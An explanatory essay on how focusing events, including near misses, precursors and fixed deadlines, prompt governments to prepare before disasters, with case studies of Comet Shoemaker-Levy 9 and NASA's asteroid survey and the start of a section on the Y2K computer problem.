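# Focusing events that led governments to prepare before any disaster

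## Focusing events, and how one can come before a disaster

A focusing event is a sudden event that draws public and official attention to a problem and can lead to a change of policy. The usual examples are disasters such as oil spills, earthquakes and hijackings, after which legislatures pass measures they had ignored or blocked for years. Political scientists have studied this pattern since the 1980s, mainly in the United States, and most of their cases begin after people have died or oil has reached a coastline.

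Governments sometimes act before a disaster. In 1994 fragments of a comet struck Jupiter, and members of the US Congress asked for a search for asteroids that might strike the Earth. In the late 1990s governments and companies repaired their computers before the date changed to 2000, and in 2005 ministries wrote pandemic plans against a bird flu that had infected very few people. In each case something short of a disaster seems to have prompted preparation, as a disaster usually does. But a government may have been about to act anyway, and telling whether it was requires some account of how problems get attention.

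### How a problem reaches the agenda

A government's agenda is the list of problems that its officials are seriously working on at a given time. The list is short because attention is scarce. Signé (2026) observes in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that limited bandwidth, competing demands and outside shocks all keep problems off it. The most widely used account of which problems reach the agenda comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. Kingdon built on the work of three earlier theorists, Cohen, March and Olsen, who had called organisations "collections of choices looking for problems", meaning that people in an organisation often hold a solution first and then look for a problem it might solve. Kingdon kept that idea and sorted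 the activity around a government into three streams that run largely independently of each other.

The problem stream holds the conditions that people think government ought to fix. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists draft, cost and argue over, often for years before any minister takes an interest. The politics stream holds elections, party strengths, interest groups and politicians' sense of the public mood. Change becomes possible during a policy window, a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Someone still has to join the three, and Kingdon calls that person or group a policy entrepreneur. This can be an official, scientist, campaigner or lobbyist who has a solution ready and presses for it when the window opens. Because windows close quickly, the solution usually has to exist before the problem gets attention.

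In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book and 334 journal articles that applied his framework between 2014 and 2022. They also repeat a longstanding criticism that people who use the framework use the same terms but define them differently. It therefore helps to define terms carefully, especially "event".

Kingdon described three ways a condition can come to officials' attention. The first is an indicator, a measure that shows a problem growing or shrinking, such as the share of a country's road bridges that inspectors rate as unsound. The second is feedback, which is what officials learn from running or evaluating existing programmes. An audit might show, for example, that the bridge repair fund went mostly to bridges in good condition. The third is a focusing event, such as a bridge collapsing into a river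 at rush hour.

Indicators and feedback often prompt no response. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) quotes Kingdon's remark that problems need "a little push to get the attention of people in and ...". Numbers in particular need someone to interpret them. In *Information Matters…Sometimes*, DeLeo points out that interest groups fight over which measure of a problem the government should accept, and that a change in the figures matters only where organised groups are ready to use it.

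A disaster draws attention more easily, partly because its harm happens in one place and at one moment. Kingdon's example was the air crash. Flying is safer than driving, but road deaths happen a few at a time, while a crash can kill a planeload of people at once. Two events close together draw more attention than one. Kingdon interviewed transport specialists over several years, and they mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago the following year.

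Attention to a problem often does not lead to policy. Signé describes later work by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that splits Kingdon's window into an agenda window, in which a problem and a proposal meet, and a decision window, in which somebody has to find the votes. Many issues get through the first window but not the second. School shootings in the United States, for example, draw attention every time but do not often lead to new policy. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain that this is because rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the cause and the solution.

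### Birkland's definition

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely. He applied it to crises and disasters, to symbols that catch on (the CAT scanner, an expensive piece of hospital equipment, came to stand for the rising cost of medicine), and to the personal experiences of policy makers. Thomas Birkland, the political scientist who did the most to make the concept measurable, limited it to disasters and similar events. His book *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The book's definition of a focusing event, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues reproduce in full, has five features.

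A focusing event is sudden, so everyone notices the problem at once. Suddenness also lets officials call the event unforeseeable and blame it on chance. The event is relatively rare, unlike daily road deaths. It is harmful, or it is an event "revealing the possibility of future harms". The harm affects, or could affect, a definable area or a "community of interest", such as airline passengers. Policy makers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously", which makes it hard for an agency or an industry to establish its own interpretation before anyone else hears of it.

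Under the third feature, an event qualifies if it injures people or if it only shows that people could come to harm later. The fourth feature likewise includes harms that "could be" concentrated somewhere. Kingdon too had thought that a crisis could warn of a larger one. The theory has therefore covered early warnings since 1997 and needs no exception for them. Birkland made little use of this in his own measurements, though. He measured the size of an event by the number of people killed or the value of the property damaged, along with the number of people whom such an event might affect, and a harmless event scores zero on the first two scales.

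One of Birkland's cases comes close to that zero. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant and part of its fuel melted. By all accounts the accident killed no one, and it did no visible damage. Birkland compared the hearings that followed with those held after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil on the Alaskan coast in 1989. After the spill, oil companies became less willing to appear before Congress, and those that did talked about spills in general. The nuclear industry was much more willing to appear, and its representatives argued that the accident was a success because redundant safety systems had worked. The oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over spill legislation, while the nuclear accident had much less tangible results in a debate that was already polarised. An event without victims can reveal a danger, but it leaves interested parties a lot of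 room to explain the danger away.

Birkland writes of *potential* focusing events, meaning events with features that can focus attention, whether or not they do. No one can know on the day how much an event will focus attention, so Birkland looked for effects over the next two years. In the 2019 paper, Birkland is even more cautious, arguing that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but does not create policies out of nothing. Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the political right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years. The aviation security laws that followed likewise brought together measures that specialists had been discussing long before the attacks.

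Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described how public attention to a problem rises and fades in five stages, which he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, a bad condition exists but only some experts and interest groups worry about it. Then a dramatic series of events brings "alarmed discovery", along with confidence that society can soon fix the problem. In the third stage, people begin to see how much money a fix would take and what comforts they would have to give up, since many of them benefit from the problem itself (Downs's example was the car, which causes smog but also gets people to work). Interest then declines as some people lose heart, some prefer not to think about the problem and others get bored, and usually a newer issue is starting to replace it. The last stage is a long period of low attention with occasional revivals. Downs noted that the agencies and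 programmes a government founds during the alarm almost always outlive it and often continue to have some effect. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the idea and found that organisational activity was highest during the peak of public concern or just after it. Downs thought the cycle was most likely for problems that most people do not suffer from directly, and a danger that has not yet hurt anyone is the extreme case.

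### Problems that have not happened yet

Rob DeLeo, a policy scholar at Bentley University in Massachusetts, has spent much of a career studying that limiting case. *Anticipatory‐Conjectural Policy Problems* (DeLeo 2010) defines the problems in its title as those "that have yet to have any substantive impact on a given population". Officials who take up such a problem are acting on a conjecture, before any harm has occurred and while it is acutely uncertain whether it will. DeLeo set out to extend Birkland's concept of focusing events to these problems, using H5N1 bird flu as the test case. Because the definition refers to "a given population", a problem can be anticipatory for Americans while it is already killing people in Southeast Asia.

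DeLeo's later book, *Anticipatory Policymaking*, covers nanotechnology and global warming alongside pandemic flu. In an endorsement for the publisher, Birkland called it "a useful corrective" to the notion that the policy process is inactive until a disaster occurs. Endorsements are promotional, but the book might seem to challenge Birkland's own work. DeLeo acknowledges that anticipation is uncommon. In an interview with a Bentley staff writer, which appears in Murphy's *Getting Ready for Disaster*, DeLeo gives the reasons: governments spend far more on relief than on preparedness, hesitate to commit scarce money to a problem that may never arise, and cannot show what the money bought if it doesn't.

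In the same interview, DeLeo treats focusing events as reactive and puts more hope in indicators, such as counts of cases and deaths. Yet the 2010 paper had tried to classify bird flu as a focusing event. This leaves the theory unclear on whether bird flu was an event at all or only a set of indicators. Birkland had already argued in 2006 that a flu pandemic was a different kind of disaster from a hurricane, because people could see it coming, and public health problems become known slowly as the indicators accumulate.

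In 2021 DeLeo, Birkland and two co-authors returned to the boundary between the two ideas, using COVID-19, which many commentators and scholars were calling a focusing event. The pandemic fits the 1997 definition badly. It was harmful and rare, but it was not sudden for American officials. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, the United States reported its first case on 20 January 2020, and the first known spread within American communities came in late February. The harm was also global rather than concentrated in one place. Officials and the public did not learn of the pandemic at the same time, either. Federal health agencies were working on the virus in the first week of January, but widespread coverage began only in February and March.

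COVID-19 dominated the agenda. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues counted mentions of new diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* over 103 quarters and compared them with the number of cases. By their reading, a rise of one standard deviation in COVID-19 cases went with almost 70% more entries in the *Record* and over 300% more stories in the *Times*. (They read the coefficients directly as percentages. Coefficients in this type of model are normally on a log scale, which would make the real effects larger.) The results for bird flu and SARS are more relevant to dangers that have not yet struck, because Congress was evidently not responding to the number of people who had fallen ill. About eight additional human cases of bird flu worldwide went with 32% more entries in the *Record*, while about 685 additional cases of SARS went with 16% more.

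Some researchers still consider COVID-19 a focusing event. The 2026 article *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls the pandemic "a prime example of a massive global focusing event". The disagreement is largely about the definition. COVID-19 was one of the largest focusing events on record if the term covers whatever takes over the agenda, but it does not qualify if a focusing event must have Birkland's five features.

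The 2021 paper places indicators and events on a continuum instead of treating them as separate things, according to how fast the indicators accumulate and how long the episode lasts. Most hurricanes and terrorist attacks are fast and brief, while COVID-19 was fast and long. The Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s were slow and brief, and Congress largely ignored them. Bird flu was slow and long, which left time to prepare. In *Information Matters…Sometimes*, DeLeo concludes from the contrast that a count that rises quickly almost always gets attention but leaves no time to assemble proposals and coalitions, so few new laws follow. Officials often ignore a count that rises slowly, but when they do notice it, substantial change is, counterintuitively, more likely. The evidence comes from a handful of diseases in one country, in a field where people mostly trust the figures, and DeLeo says other fields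 may differ.

### A test in four parts

Call a signal that moves policy on a danger, before that danger has caused a disaster for those who act, an *anticipatory focusing event*. "Signal" is wider than "event" on purpose. A run of bird flu cases is not an event in Birkland's sense, but it may do an event's work. A term this wide could swallow every instance of government foresight, so a case has to meet four conditions:

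1. There was an identifiable signal.
2. The danger had not yet caused a disaster for those who acted.
3. Policy changed afterwards.
4. The change would probably not have come then without the signal.

The first condition is that people at the time could point to a specific signal, such as a near-collision, a published series of case counts or a date on the calendar. This guards against picking a signal in hindsight. It resembles Birkland's requirement that nearly everyone in the affected policy community be able to place a focusing event at a time and a location. A slow shift in expert opinion does not qualify, even if the opinion was well founded.

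The important words in the second are "for those who acted", which serve the same purpose as DeLeo's "given population". A danger may have killed thousands of people somewhere else, or a century ago, and still be new to the government now deciding what to do about it. How much harm amounts to a disaster is a matter of judgement, and no definition in this literature settles it.

Under the third, somebody has to pass a law, write a regulation, pay for a programme or set up an office; speeches and hearings are not enough. The kind of change also matters. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues warn that many laws passed after disasters merely send extra money to existing institutions and leave the old arrangements as they were. There is no reason to expect laws passed before disasters to be any better.

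The fourth condition is the hardest, because a change that follows an event may have been coming anyway. Two other political scientists, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, found that the alliance between the Atomic Energy Commission and its supporters in Congress to promote nuclear power had fallen apart by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island. They judged that civilian nuclear power was by then, for practical purposes, dead. Many people still believe that the accident caused the American nuclear industry's collapse, since orders for new plants had dwindled by the early 1980s.

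The *Exxon Valdez* case supports the opposite conclusion. Congress had failed to pass an oil-spill law for fourteen years and passed one in 1990, the year after the spill. When a legislature repeatedly refuses a measure, then adopts it soon after a signal, and nothing else important has changed in between, the signal is the most likely cause. The adoption must come after the signal, but the proposal can be older, as most successful proposals have been in the policy stream for years. The size of the signal's effect depends on how much sooner the reform happens. Bringing it forward by a decade is a large effect, even if the reform was likely eventually, but a month is hardly any.

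Only the first two conditions can be checked on the day of the event. The others have to be judged later, which is why Birkland uses the term "potential focusing event".

### Five kinds of signal

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, by luck or because something stopped it. It can be as sudden and public as any disaster. Its weakness as a focusing event is that when something stopped the harm, people can take this as a sign that the safeguards work. The nuclear industry exploited this weakness after Three Mile Island, and researchers who study reactions to near misses find that people are often reassured in this way.

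*Harm seen elsewhere* is less reassuring because the harm was real, but people can still dispute whether it could happen in their own country. The tsunami and nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 revived arguments about nuclear power in the United States and Europe, and Birkland notes that different countries drew different conclusions from the same accident. The comet that hit Jupiter is an extreme case of this kind, since no one was there to be harmed.

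A *precursor* is a smaller or earlier form of the danger itself, such as an animal virus that infects a few people. Unlike a near miss, which is over by the time anyone discusses it, a precursor may still be growing. It usually reaches officials as an indicator, which they have to interpret, and there is no obvious moment to raise the alarm. The kinds of event can overlap. For a government in Europe, a few human cases of a new flu in Asia are both a precursor and harm seen elsewhere.

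A *fixed deadline* is a date, known in advance, on which a danger will arrive, such as the year 2000. A deadline is not sudden, so anyone who insists on all five features of Birkland's definition will have to exclude it. But it removes the easiest reason for delay, that the danger may not arrive for years. Some policy scholars also count scheduled political events, such as elections, as focusing events, though Birkland would reserve the term for unpredictable ones.

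A *capability demonstration* is a public or official showing that an AI system can do something, whether staged, tested or discovered in use. The audience learns only that something is possible, and no accident or near miss is needed. This fits "the possibility of future harms" well enough, but it fits less well with a restriction Birkland adds in the 2019 paper, that a focusing event lies outside the main parties' control, so none of them can gain an advantage by planning it the way campaigners plan a rally. A staged demonstration is planned, and its audience may reasonably wonder what the organizers stand to gain, while a capability discovered unexpectedly in use doesn't raise that suspicion.

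### Three invented cases

Suppose two airliners with 340 people aboard pass within forty metres of each other on a foggy runway, and avoid a collision only because one pilot happens to look up. The near miss is a very easy signal to identify, and the country has never had a runway collision. The transport ministry then orders ground radar for its large airports, having turned down the regulator's request for it in each of the last three budgets. This near miss passes all four parts of the test. It would fail the fourth part if the ministry had signed the radar contract a month earlier and only mentioned the near miss in the first paragraph of the press release. It would fail the second part if a collision at another of the country's airports had killed ninety people six years earlier, because the near miss would then have reminded officials of a disaster they had already had.

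The next case is an official exercise that goes badly. A government spends two days rehearsing, on paper, the failure of a dam above a large city. By the first evening, the simulated hospitals have run out of generator fuel, and two agencies have each assumed that the other is running the evacuation. The exercise does not fit neatly under any of the five kinds. It is closest to the staged capability demonstration, except that it shows something the government *cannot* do. If the government does nothing in response, the case fails the third part. If it buys larger fuel tanks, the fourth part is still in doubt, because ministries seldom rehearse dangers they think fanciful, and the people who ordered the exercise probably already wanted the tanks. The case would meet the fourth part if there were evidence that the exercise changed somebody else's decision, such as a finance ministry that refused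 the money in the spring and released it in the autumn, giving the exercise as its reason.

In the last example, a warehouse full of batteries burns down just across the border, killing two workers. The home country has eleven warehouses of the same design, and within a year its parliament passes rules on how far they must stand from houses. For the home country this is harm seen elsewhere, and the first three parts hold. If the neighbouring country passes the same rules, whether it is preparing or reacting depends on what counts as a disaster. The two deaths are a disaster for the workers' families, but compared with a fire that could poison a whole town they look more like a precursor, and on that reading the neighbour might pass as well.

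The fourth part would fail for both countries if a treaty already required them to adopt the rules that year. If there was no treaty, the best evidence might come from a third country that had the same kind of warehouses and saw the same footage on the evening news, but whose parliament did nothing. That would show that the fire alone was not enough, and the next step would be to examine the home country's policy stream to see who had a draft ready.

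## Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 and the search for dangerous asteroids

In July 1994, astronomers around the world watched the pieces of a broken comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, fall into Jupiter. That same month, a committee of the US House of Representatives voted to have NASA, the American space agency, catalogue the large asteroids and comets that might one day hit the Earth. According to records from the time, a proposal already existed when the comet hit, and NASA did not pay for a serious search until 1998, after a different scare. Many later accounts nevertheless treat the comet's impact as the cause of both the vote and the search.

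### Twenty-one impacts in a week

Carolyn and Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered the comet in March 1993. Jupiter's gravity had already pulled it apart, probably during a close pass in July 1992. Calculations soon showed that the pieces would hit the planet in July 1994, which gave observatories about a year to prepare.

Twenty-one fragments struck Jupiter between 16 and 22 July. According to NASA's *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense*, some were over half a mile (800 metres) wide. The fragments hit the night side, just out of sight of the Earth, so telescopes on the ground saw each site only once the planet had turned. The Galileo spacecraft, on its way to Jupiter, had a direct view from 238 million kilometres away. The Hubble Space Telescope took the best pictures, which showed plumes rising and collapsing onto the cloud tops, and then the dark scars they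 left. Heidi Hammel, who led Hubble's visible-light observations and later called the event "a sort of punch in the gut", had doubted that the telescope would see anything because the comet was so small beside the planet.

*The Near-Earth Objects Survey Workgroup Report*, by Shoemaker, Boyarchuk and colleagues, put the energy of the comet's impacts on Jupiter in the millions of megatons of TNT and described fireballs and dark clouds about as large as the Earth. The largest impact on Earth in recent history, the 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia, released an estimated 10 to 15 megatons and flattened some 2,000 square kilometres of forest.

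Before Shoemaker-Levy 9, the case for worrying about impacts rested on craters and calculations. Scientists had only recently confirmed that impacts, not volcanoes, had formed many of the Earth's craters, and nobody had seen a large impact happen. George Brown, the California Democrat who chaired the House science committee, admitted at a hearing in 1993 that newcomers to the subject tended to be sceptical. He said that no asteroid had ever killed any of the members' "friends, relatives, or constituents".

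The impacts on Jupiter showed what a collision looks like and that collisions still happen, though astronomers learned little from them about how often the Earth is hit. Hubble's scientists gave at least one press conference a day for the whole week, so anyone with a television could see the impacts at the same time as the experts. The event therefore met the requirement of simultaneous discovery in Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was not sudden, though, and people who wanted an asteroid search had a year to prepare.

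### A near miss and the first proposal

On 23 March 1989, an asteroid about half a kilometre across, 1989 FC, passed within 690,000 kilometres of the Earth, less than twice the distance to the Moon. SpaceRef's *Hearing Charter* (2007), a briefing prepared for a later House hearing, gives its estimated energy as equal to that of more than a thousand one-megaton hydrogen bombs. Astronomers discovered it only after its closest approach. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry had reassured the public that its safety systems had worked, but nobody could offer that reassurance about 1989 FC because no safety system had stopped it.

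The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, responded to the close pass by recommending studies of how to find such asteroids faster and how to stop one from striking the Earth. According to *Chapter 1* of the Spaceguard report, which came out of those recommendations, the society took them to the House science committee. The committee then used the 1990 authorization bill to ask NASA for two workshops, one on detecting asteroids and another on deflecting or destroying them. It reasoned that a large impact was extremely unlikely but would have extremely large consequences, so it was "only prudent to assess the nature of the threat".

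The detection workshop produced *The Spaceguard Survey* in 1992. The report, edited by the NASA scientist David Morrison, proposed an international network of telescopes to find threatening objects. Brown's committee heard the results in March 1993, the month the Shoemakers and Levy found their comet, and gave NASA no further direction for the next sixteen months. Morrison (2002), in *Hearing Statement*, recalled that efforts to deal with the hazard had very little recognition or support outside that committee in those years.

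### The amendment of July 1994

The vehicle for the next step was H.R. 4489, a NASA authorization bill that Brown introduced before the impacts. Its progress can be set beside the comet's, using the Congressional Record's *Space Policy* index and the record of the markups (the sessions at which members amend a bill), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *H.R. 4489--NASA Authorization Act, fiscal years 1995 and 1996* (1994):

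- 25 May: Brown introduces the bill.
- 12 and 13 July: first markups.
- 16 July: the first fragment hits Jupiter.
- 20 July: last markup.
- 22 July: the last fragment hits.
- 3 August: the committee reports the bill to the House.
- 8 August: the House debates it.
- 5 October: the bill reaches the Senate floor.

The committee approved the asteroid clause as an amendment in July, though the exact day is uncertain. A full committee normally votes after its subcommittees have finished, which suggests 20 July or shortly afterwards, during the week of the impacts or just after it. But even a vote on 12 July could have been a response to the comet, because everyone involved had known for a year that the impacts were coming. Shoemaker and colleagues wrote that the committee's direction reflected "widespread public interest" in the impacts.

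Under the amendment, NASA was to coordinate with the Department of Defense and foreign space agencies to catalogue within ten years, "to the extent practicable", all comets and asteroids more than a kilometre across whose orbits cross the Earth's. Its administrator was to send Congress a plan for doing so by 1 February 1995, with a budget for 1996 to 2000.

Neither demand became law. The Planetary Society's *Every NASA Authorization* lists no NASA authorization act signed between November 1992 and October 2000. The White House's objections to the bill, set out in *Statement of Administration Policy* (Clinton, 1994), concerned space station contracts, transfers to Russia and land-imaging satellites, so the asteroid clause was probably not why the bill failed.

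In August 1994, without waiting for the Senate, NASA announced an eight-member committee to write the plan, "in response to Congressional direction". No statute required this, but NASA had good reasons to oblige the congressional committee that drafts its authorization bills. It chose Eugene Shoemaker, the comet's co-discoverer, as chairman, which put him in charge of designing the search. He is a clear example of what Kingdon meant by a policy entrepreneur.

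### A cheap plan that NASA did not fund

Shoemaker's committee delivered its report in June 1995, four months after the deadline in the bill. It estimated that about 2,000 near-Earth objects were larger than a kilometre and that astronomers had found about 7% of them. NASA was then spending about $1 million a year on searches. The committee calculated that, at that rate, astronomers would have found about a quarter of the large objects in ten years and would not reach 90% until around the middle of the twenty-first century.

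The proposed alternative would cost $24 million over five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. It relied mainly on two telescopes with mirrors about two metres across, fitted with large electronic detectors called charge-coupled devices. One of the telescopes was already under construction. The committee expected this system to find 60–70% of the short-period objects by the end of 2006 and more than 90% five years later. With help from the US Air Force and other countries, it might reach 90% by 2006.

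Better detectors were making an asteroid search cheaper every year, which was a reason to search that had nothing to do with the comet's collision with Jupiter. The Air Force had sponsored the detectors' development, and they had improved so much since the 1992 report that the new plan could use fewer and smaller telescopes.

Even so, NASA did not fund the search at the level Shoemaker's committee had proposed. At a House hearing on 21 May 1998, Dana Rohrabacher, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, complained that the agency had never done so, yet could find $50 million for the vice president's project to send pictures of the Earth into people's living rooms. According to a NASA memo on the hearing, *Asteroids* (1998), the agency's witness, Carl Pilcher, replied that NASA was committed to cataloguing 90% of the objects larger than a kilometre within a decade and had doubled the search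 budget to $3 million a year. He said it would not build the dedicated two-metre telescope because upgrades to existing telescopes would be enough. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who had served on Shoemaker's committee, told the hearing that the funding was still a third to a half too low.

On 14 July 1998 NASA announced a Near-Earth Object Program Office at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California to coordinate the work.

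### Who set the 90% goal

Most popular histories credit Congress with setting the search goal. According to NASA's retrospective, Congress had by 1998 officially directed the agency to find 90% of the kilometre-sized asteroids, and its members had the Hubble images "fresh in their minds". The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects* (2018) refers to a "1998 Congressional request", and Howell, in *Shoemaker-Levy 9*, calls it a mandate.

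The documents from 1998 do not fit the claim that Congress mandated the survey that year. Pilcher presented the 90% figure to the subcommittee as an objective in NASA's own strategic plan. Clark Chapman, a planetary scientist who had testified at the same hearing, wrote three weeks later in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan* (1998) that the goal came from the Shoemaker report and that NASA had "recently adopted" it. He then urged Congress to mandate the full survey, "e.g. in authorization language", which he would have had little reason to do if Congress had just mandated it. The 2007 House briefing, which goes through Congress's actions on asteroids year by year, also lists no congressional action for 1998, only NASA's founding of the survey and its office.

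The House committee asked for a plan in 1994, in a bill that never became law, and NASA set itself a goal in 1998. Of these acts, the one of 2005 was the first with a numerical target for finding asteroids, and it covered much smaller objects. In the 1994 text, the committee asked for "all" the large objects, as far as practicable, rather than 90%. That percentage came from the astronomers' planning.

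An agency can drop or underfund its own goal without breaking any law, and NASA had done much the same with the Shoemaker plan for three years. Even without a law, NASA largely did what the failed bill had called for, mostly because people in Congress and astronomy kept pressing for it.

### Whether the comet caused the search

The impacts on Jupiter meet the first two conditions for an anticipatory focusing event because the signal was unusually easy to identify and the Americans who acted had not experienced an asteroid disaster.

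The third condition, that policy changed, is harder to meet. A clause in a bill that never passed does not meet it, and a temporary committee that writes a plan hardly does. If NASA doubled its search budget to reach $3 million in 1998, it had been spending about $1.5 million a year before that, compared with about $1 million in 1995. Nearly four years after the comet hit Jupiter, annual spending had therefore risen by perhaps half a million dollars. Policy changed in 1998, when NASA had a goal, a larger budget and an office.

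That delay makes it much harder to show that the change depended on the comet, because by then an asteroid scare could also have prompted it. On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the clearing house for asteroid observations at Harvard, announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 would pass very close to the Earth in 2028 and had a small chance of hitting it. The story led the evening news and made headlines around the world the next day. Within hours of receiving the full data, astronomers in Pasadena and Helsinki calculated that the chance was essentially zero, and late on 12 March Marsden withdrew the prediction. Chapman (1998) argued in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* that the observations available by the previous December had already ruled out an impact. Marsden came to agree in April, then disputed it again.

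The hearing came ten weeks after this false alarm, and the new office four months after it. The scare also influenced the office's duties. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *JPL Selected for Near-Earth Object Program Office* (1998) lists among them communication between astronomers and the public if anyone found a hazardous object, which is what had gone wrong in March.

Whether the scare also produced the goal and the money is less clear. In his account of the scare, dated 5 April and updated on 22 April, Chapman already called the 90% target NASA's "stated goal, not yet implemented". NASA had adopted it within six weeks of the scare, and quite possibly before the scare. The idea for an office also had another source. On the day of the hearing, The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* (1998) reported that NASA was considering proposals for one based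 on a researchers' meeting in Houston in March. NASA spent more than $13 billion a year and could have found an extra $1.5 million in ten weeks, so the timing does not settle whether the scare produced the money.

NASA had stated its goal before the release of *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two Hollywood films about objects on course for the Earth, so neither film can explain it. *Deep Impact* opened on 8 May 1998 and *Armageddon* on 1 July. Howell writes that Congress acted after the films were released, and *Deep Impact* may have increased attendance at the hearing two weeks after it opened.

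The other rival explanation is that Brown and the astronomers would have got their search anyway, and there is a strong case for it. The 1990 request, the 1992 report and the 1993 hearing all came before the impacts. The amendment went through Brown's own committee as part of his own bill, so its passage is weak evidence that the comet changed anyone's mind. There was also no long deadlock for the comet to break, as there had been over oil spills before the *Exxon Valdez*. Morrison (1999), in *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown*, called Brown the survey's strongest supporter in Congress, so he would probably have asked NASA for a plan eventually.

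Still, Brown's committee had not ordered a plan after the 1993 hearing, and it did so when the comet arrived. The impacts most likely brought the plan forward by a year or several, and did much less for the search itself. Without them, NASA might have faced the press and the subcommittee in the spring of 1998 with a six-year-old proposal for bigger telescopes. Instead, it had a costed plan with a target it could adopt. The comet therefore probably meets the fourth condition as the cause of the plan. It was one of several causes of the funded survey, and the evidence does not show that it was the decisive one.

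At the 1998 hearing, Representative Ralph Hall asked whether there had to be a calamity before anyone took the subject seriously. No calamity was needed, but it took nine years, during which there was a near miss, a comet's collision with Jupiter and a false alarm.

### What the survey cost and found

The survey was cheap. NASA spent $3 million on it in 1998. The House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003), the record of an October 2002 hearing, gives $3.5 million for each of the two previous years, and by 2006 the figure was $4.1 million. The total from 1998 to 2010 was roughly $40–55 million, excluding what the Air Force spent on its telescopes, which two of the main search projects used. The full cost to the government was therefore higher.

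By October 2002 astronomers had found more than 600 of the large objects, and by December 2006 they had found 701. NASA reached 90% by the end of 2010. That was late by the survey's usual target date, the end of 2008, but not by the July 1998 announcement of the new office, which had said "by the end of the next decade".

The percentages somewhat overstate what the telescopes achieved, because astronomers also lowered their estimate of how many large asteroids exist. In 1995 they thought there were 2,000 and knew of about 140, which left 1,860 unknown. By the end of 2006 they had found 701 and put the total at 1,100, which left only about 400 unknown. Of that drop of roughly 1,460, about 560 came from discoveries and 900 from the lower estimate. Measured against the old estimate, 701 would have been 35% of the population instead of 64%.

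Finding these objects lowered the estimated risk, even though nobody deflected any of them. In 1998 Chapman put the chance of an impact large enough to threaten civilisation at about 1 in 300,000 a year, or 1 in 10,000 over thirty years. (Shoemaker's committee had estimated one in a thousand over an average American's lifetime, which implies a yearly rate about four times as high.) Nearly all of this risk came from asteroids that no one had found. Once astronomers have worked out an asteroid's orbit, they can almost always rule out a collision for decades ahead. If they find 90% of the large ones and none is on course for the Earth, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the other 10%, and the risk over thirty years drops to 1 in 100,000.

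The survey left the asteroids as dangerous as before. Either one of them was going to hit the Earth in those thirty years or none was, and the survey could only help people learn which. On Chapman's numbers, it had about a 9 in 100,000 chance of finding an asteroid on a collision course. Most likely it would find none and only reassure people. If it did find one, the estimated risk of an impact would have risen from 1 in 10,000 to near certainty, and governments would probably have had years to try to push the asteroid aside.

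## The year 2000 computer problem and its fixed deadline

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, had a known date, unlike the next comet impact on Earth. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies from the General Accounting Office, the US government's audit office, warned that many systems could malfunction at 12:01 on New Year's morning. Governments and companies spent several years and, by most estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing the date faults. They did so without a disaster or any single event as striking as the comet impacts on Jupiter.

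### What the fault was

A program works out a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. In 1999, a program with two-digit years correctly calculated the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34, but in 2000 it calculated 00 − 65 = −65. A pension system might reject that age and stop, or ignore the minus sign and treat a 35-year-old as a pensioner. Two-digit years also caused errors when programs compared dates. In 1999, a bank card that expired in "00" looked 99 years out of date, and a list in date order put January 2000 before the whole twentieth century. Some programmers had also forgotten that 2000, unlike 1900, was a leap year.

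Leaving the century out of dates once made sense. Thomas (2017), who ran Deloitte's international Y2K services in the 1990s, explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that data in the 1960s often sat on punched cards with 80 columns, and computer storage was very expensive. Programmers kept the habit because they assumed their programs would be replaced long before 2000. Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan had written such programs in the 1960s and 1970s, and reportedly told Congress in 1998 that he was "one of the culprits".

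Programmers had two main ways to repair a program without replacing it. They could expand every year to four digits, which fixed the problem permanently but meant changing the programs, the stored data and every connected system together. The cheaper method, windowing, left the data alone and added a rule to determine the century. For example, a program might read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. In 2000, it would then correctly calculate the age of a person born in "65" as 35. This rule would fail once the program had to handle dates after 2019.

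Most of the work was finding the dates and testing the repairs. Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department study, give the example of the railway Union Pacific, which had 12 million lines of code in 7,000 programs. It expected the conversion to take 200,000 hours, or a hundred people working for a year. Young (2000), who managed two such projects, estimated in the article *Reflection on Y2K* that testing took between 50% and 80% of the total effort.

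### Business software and embedded chips

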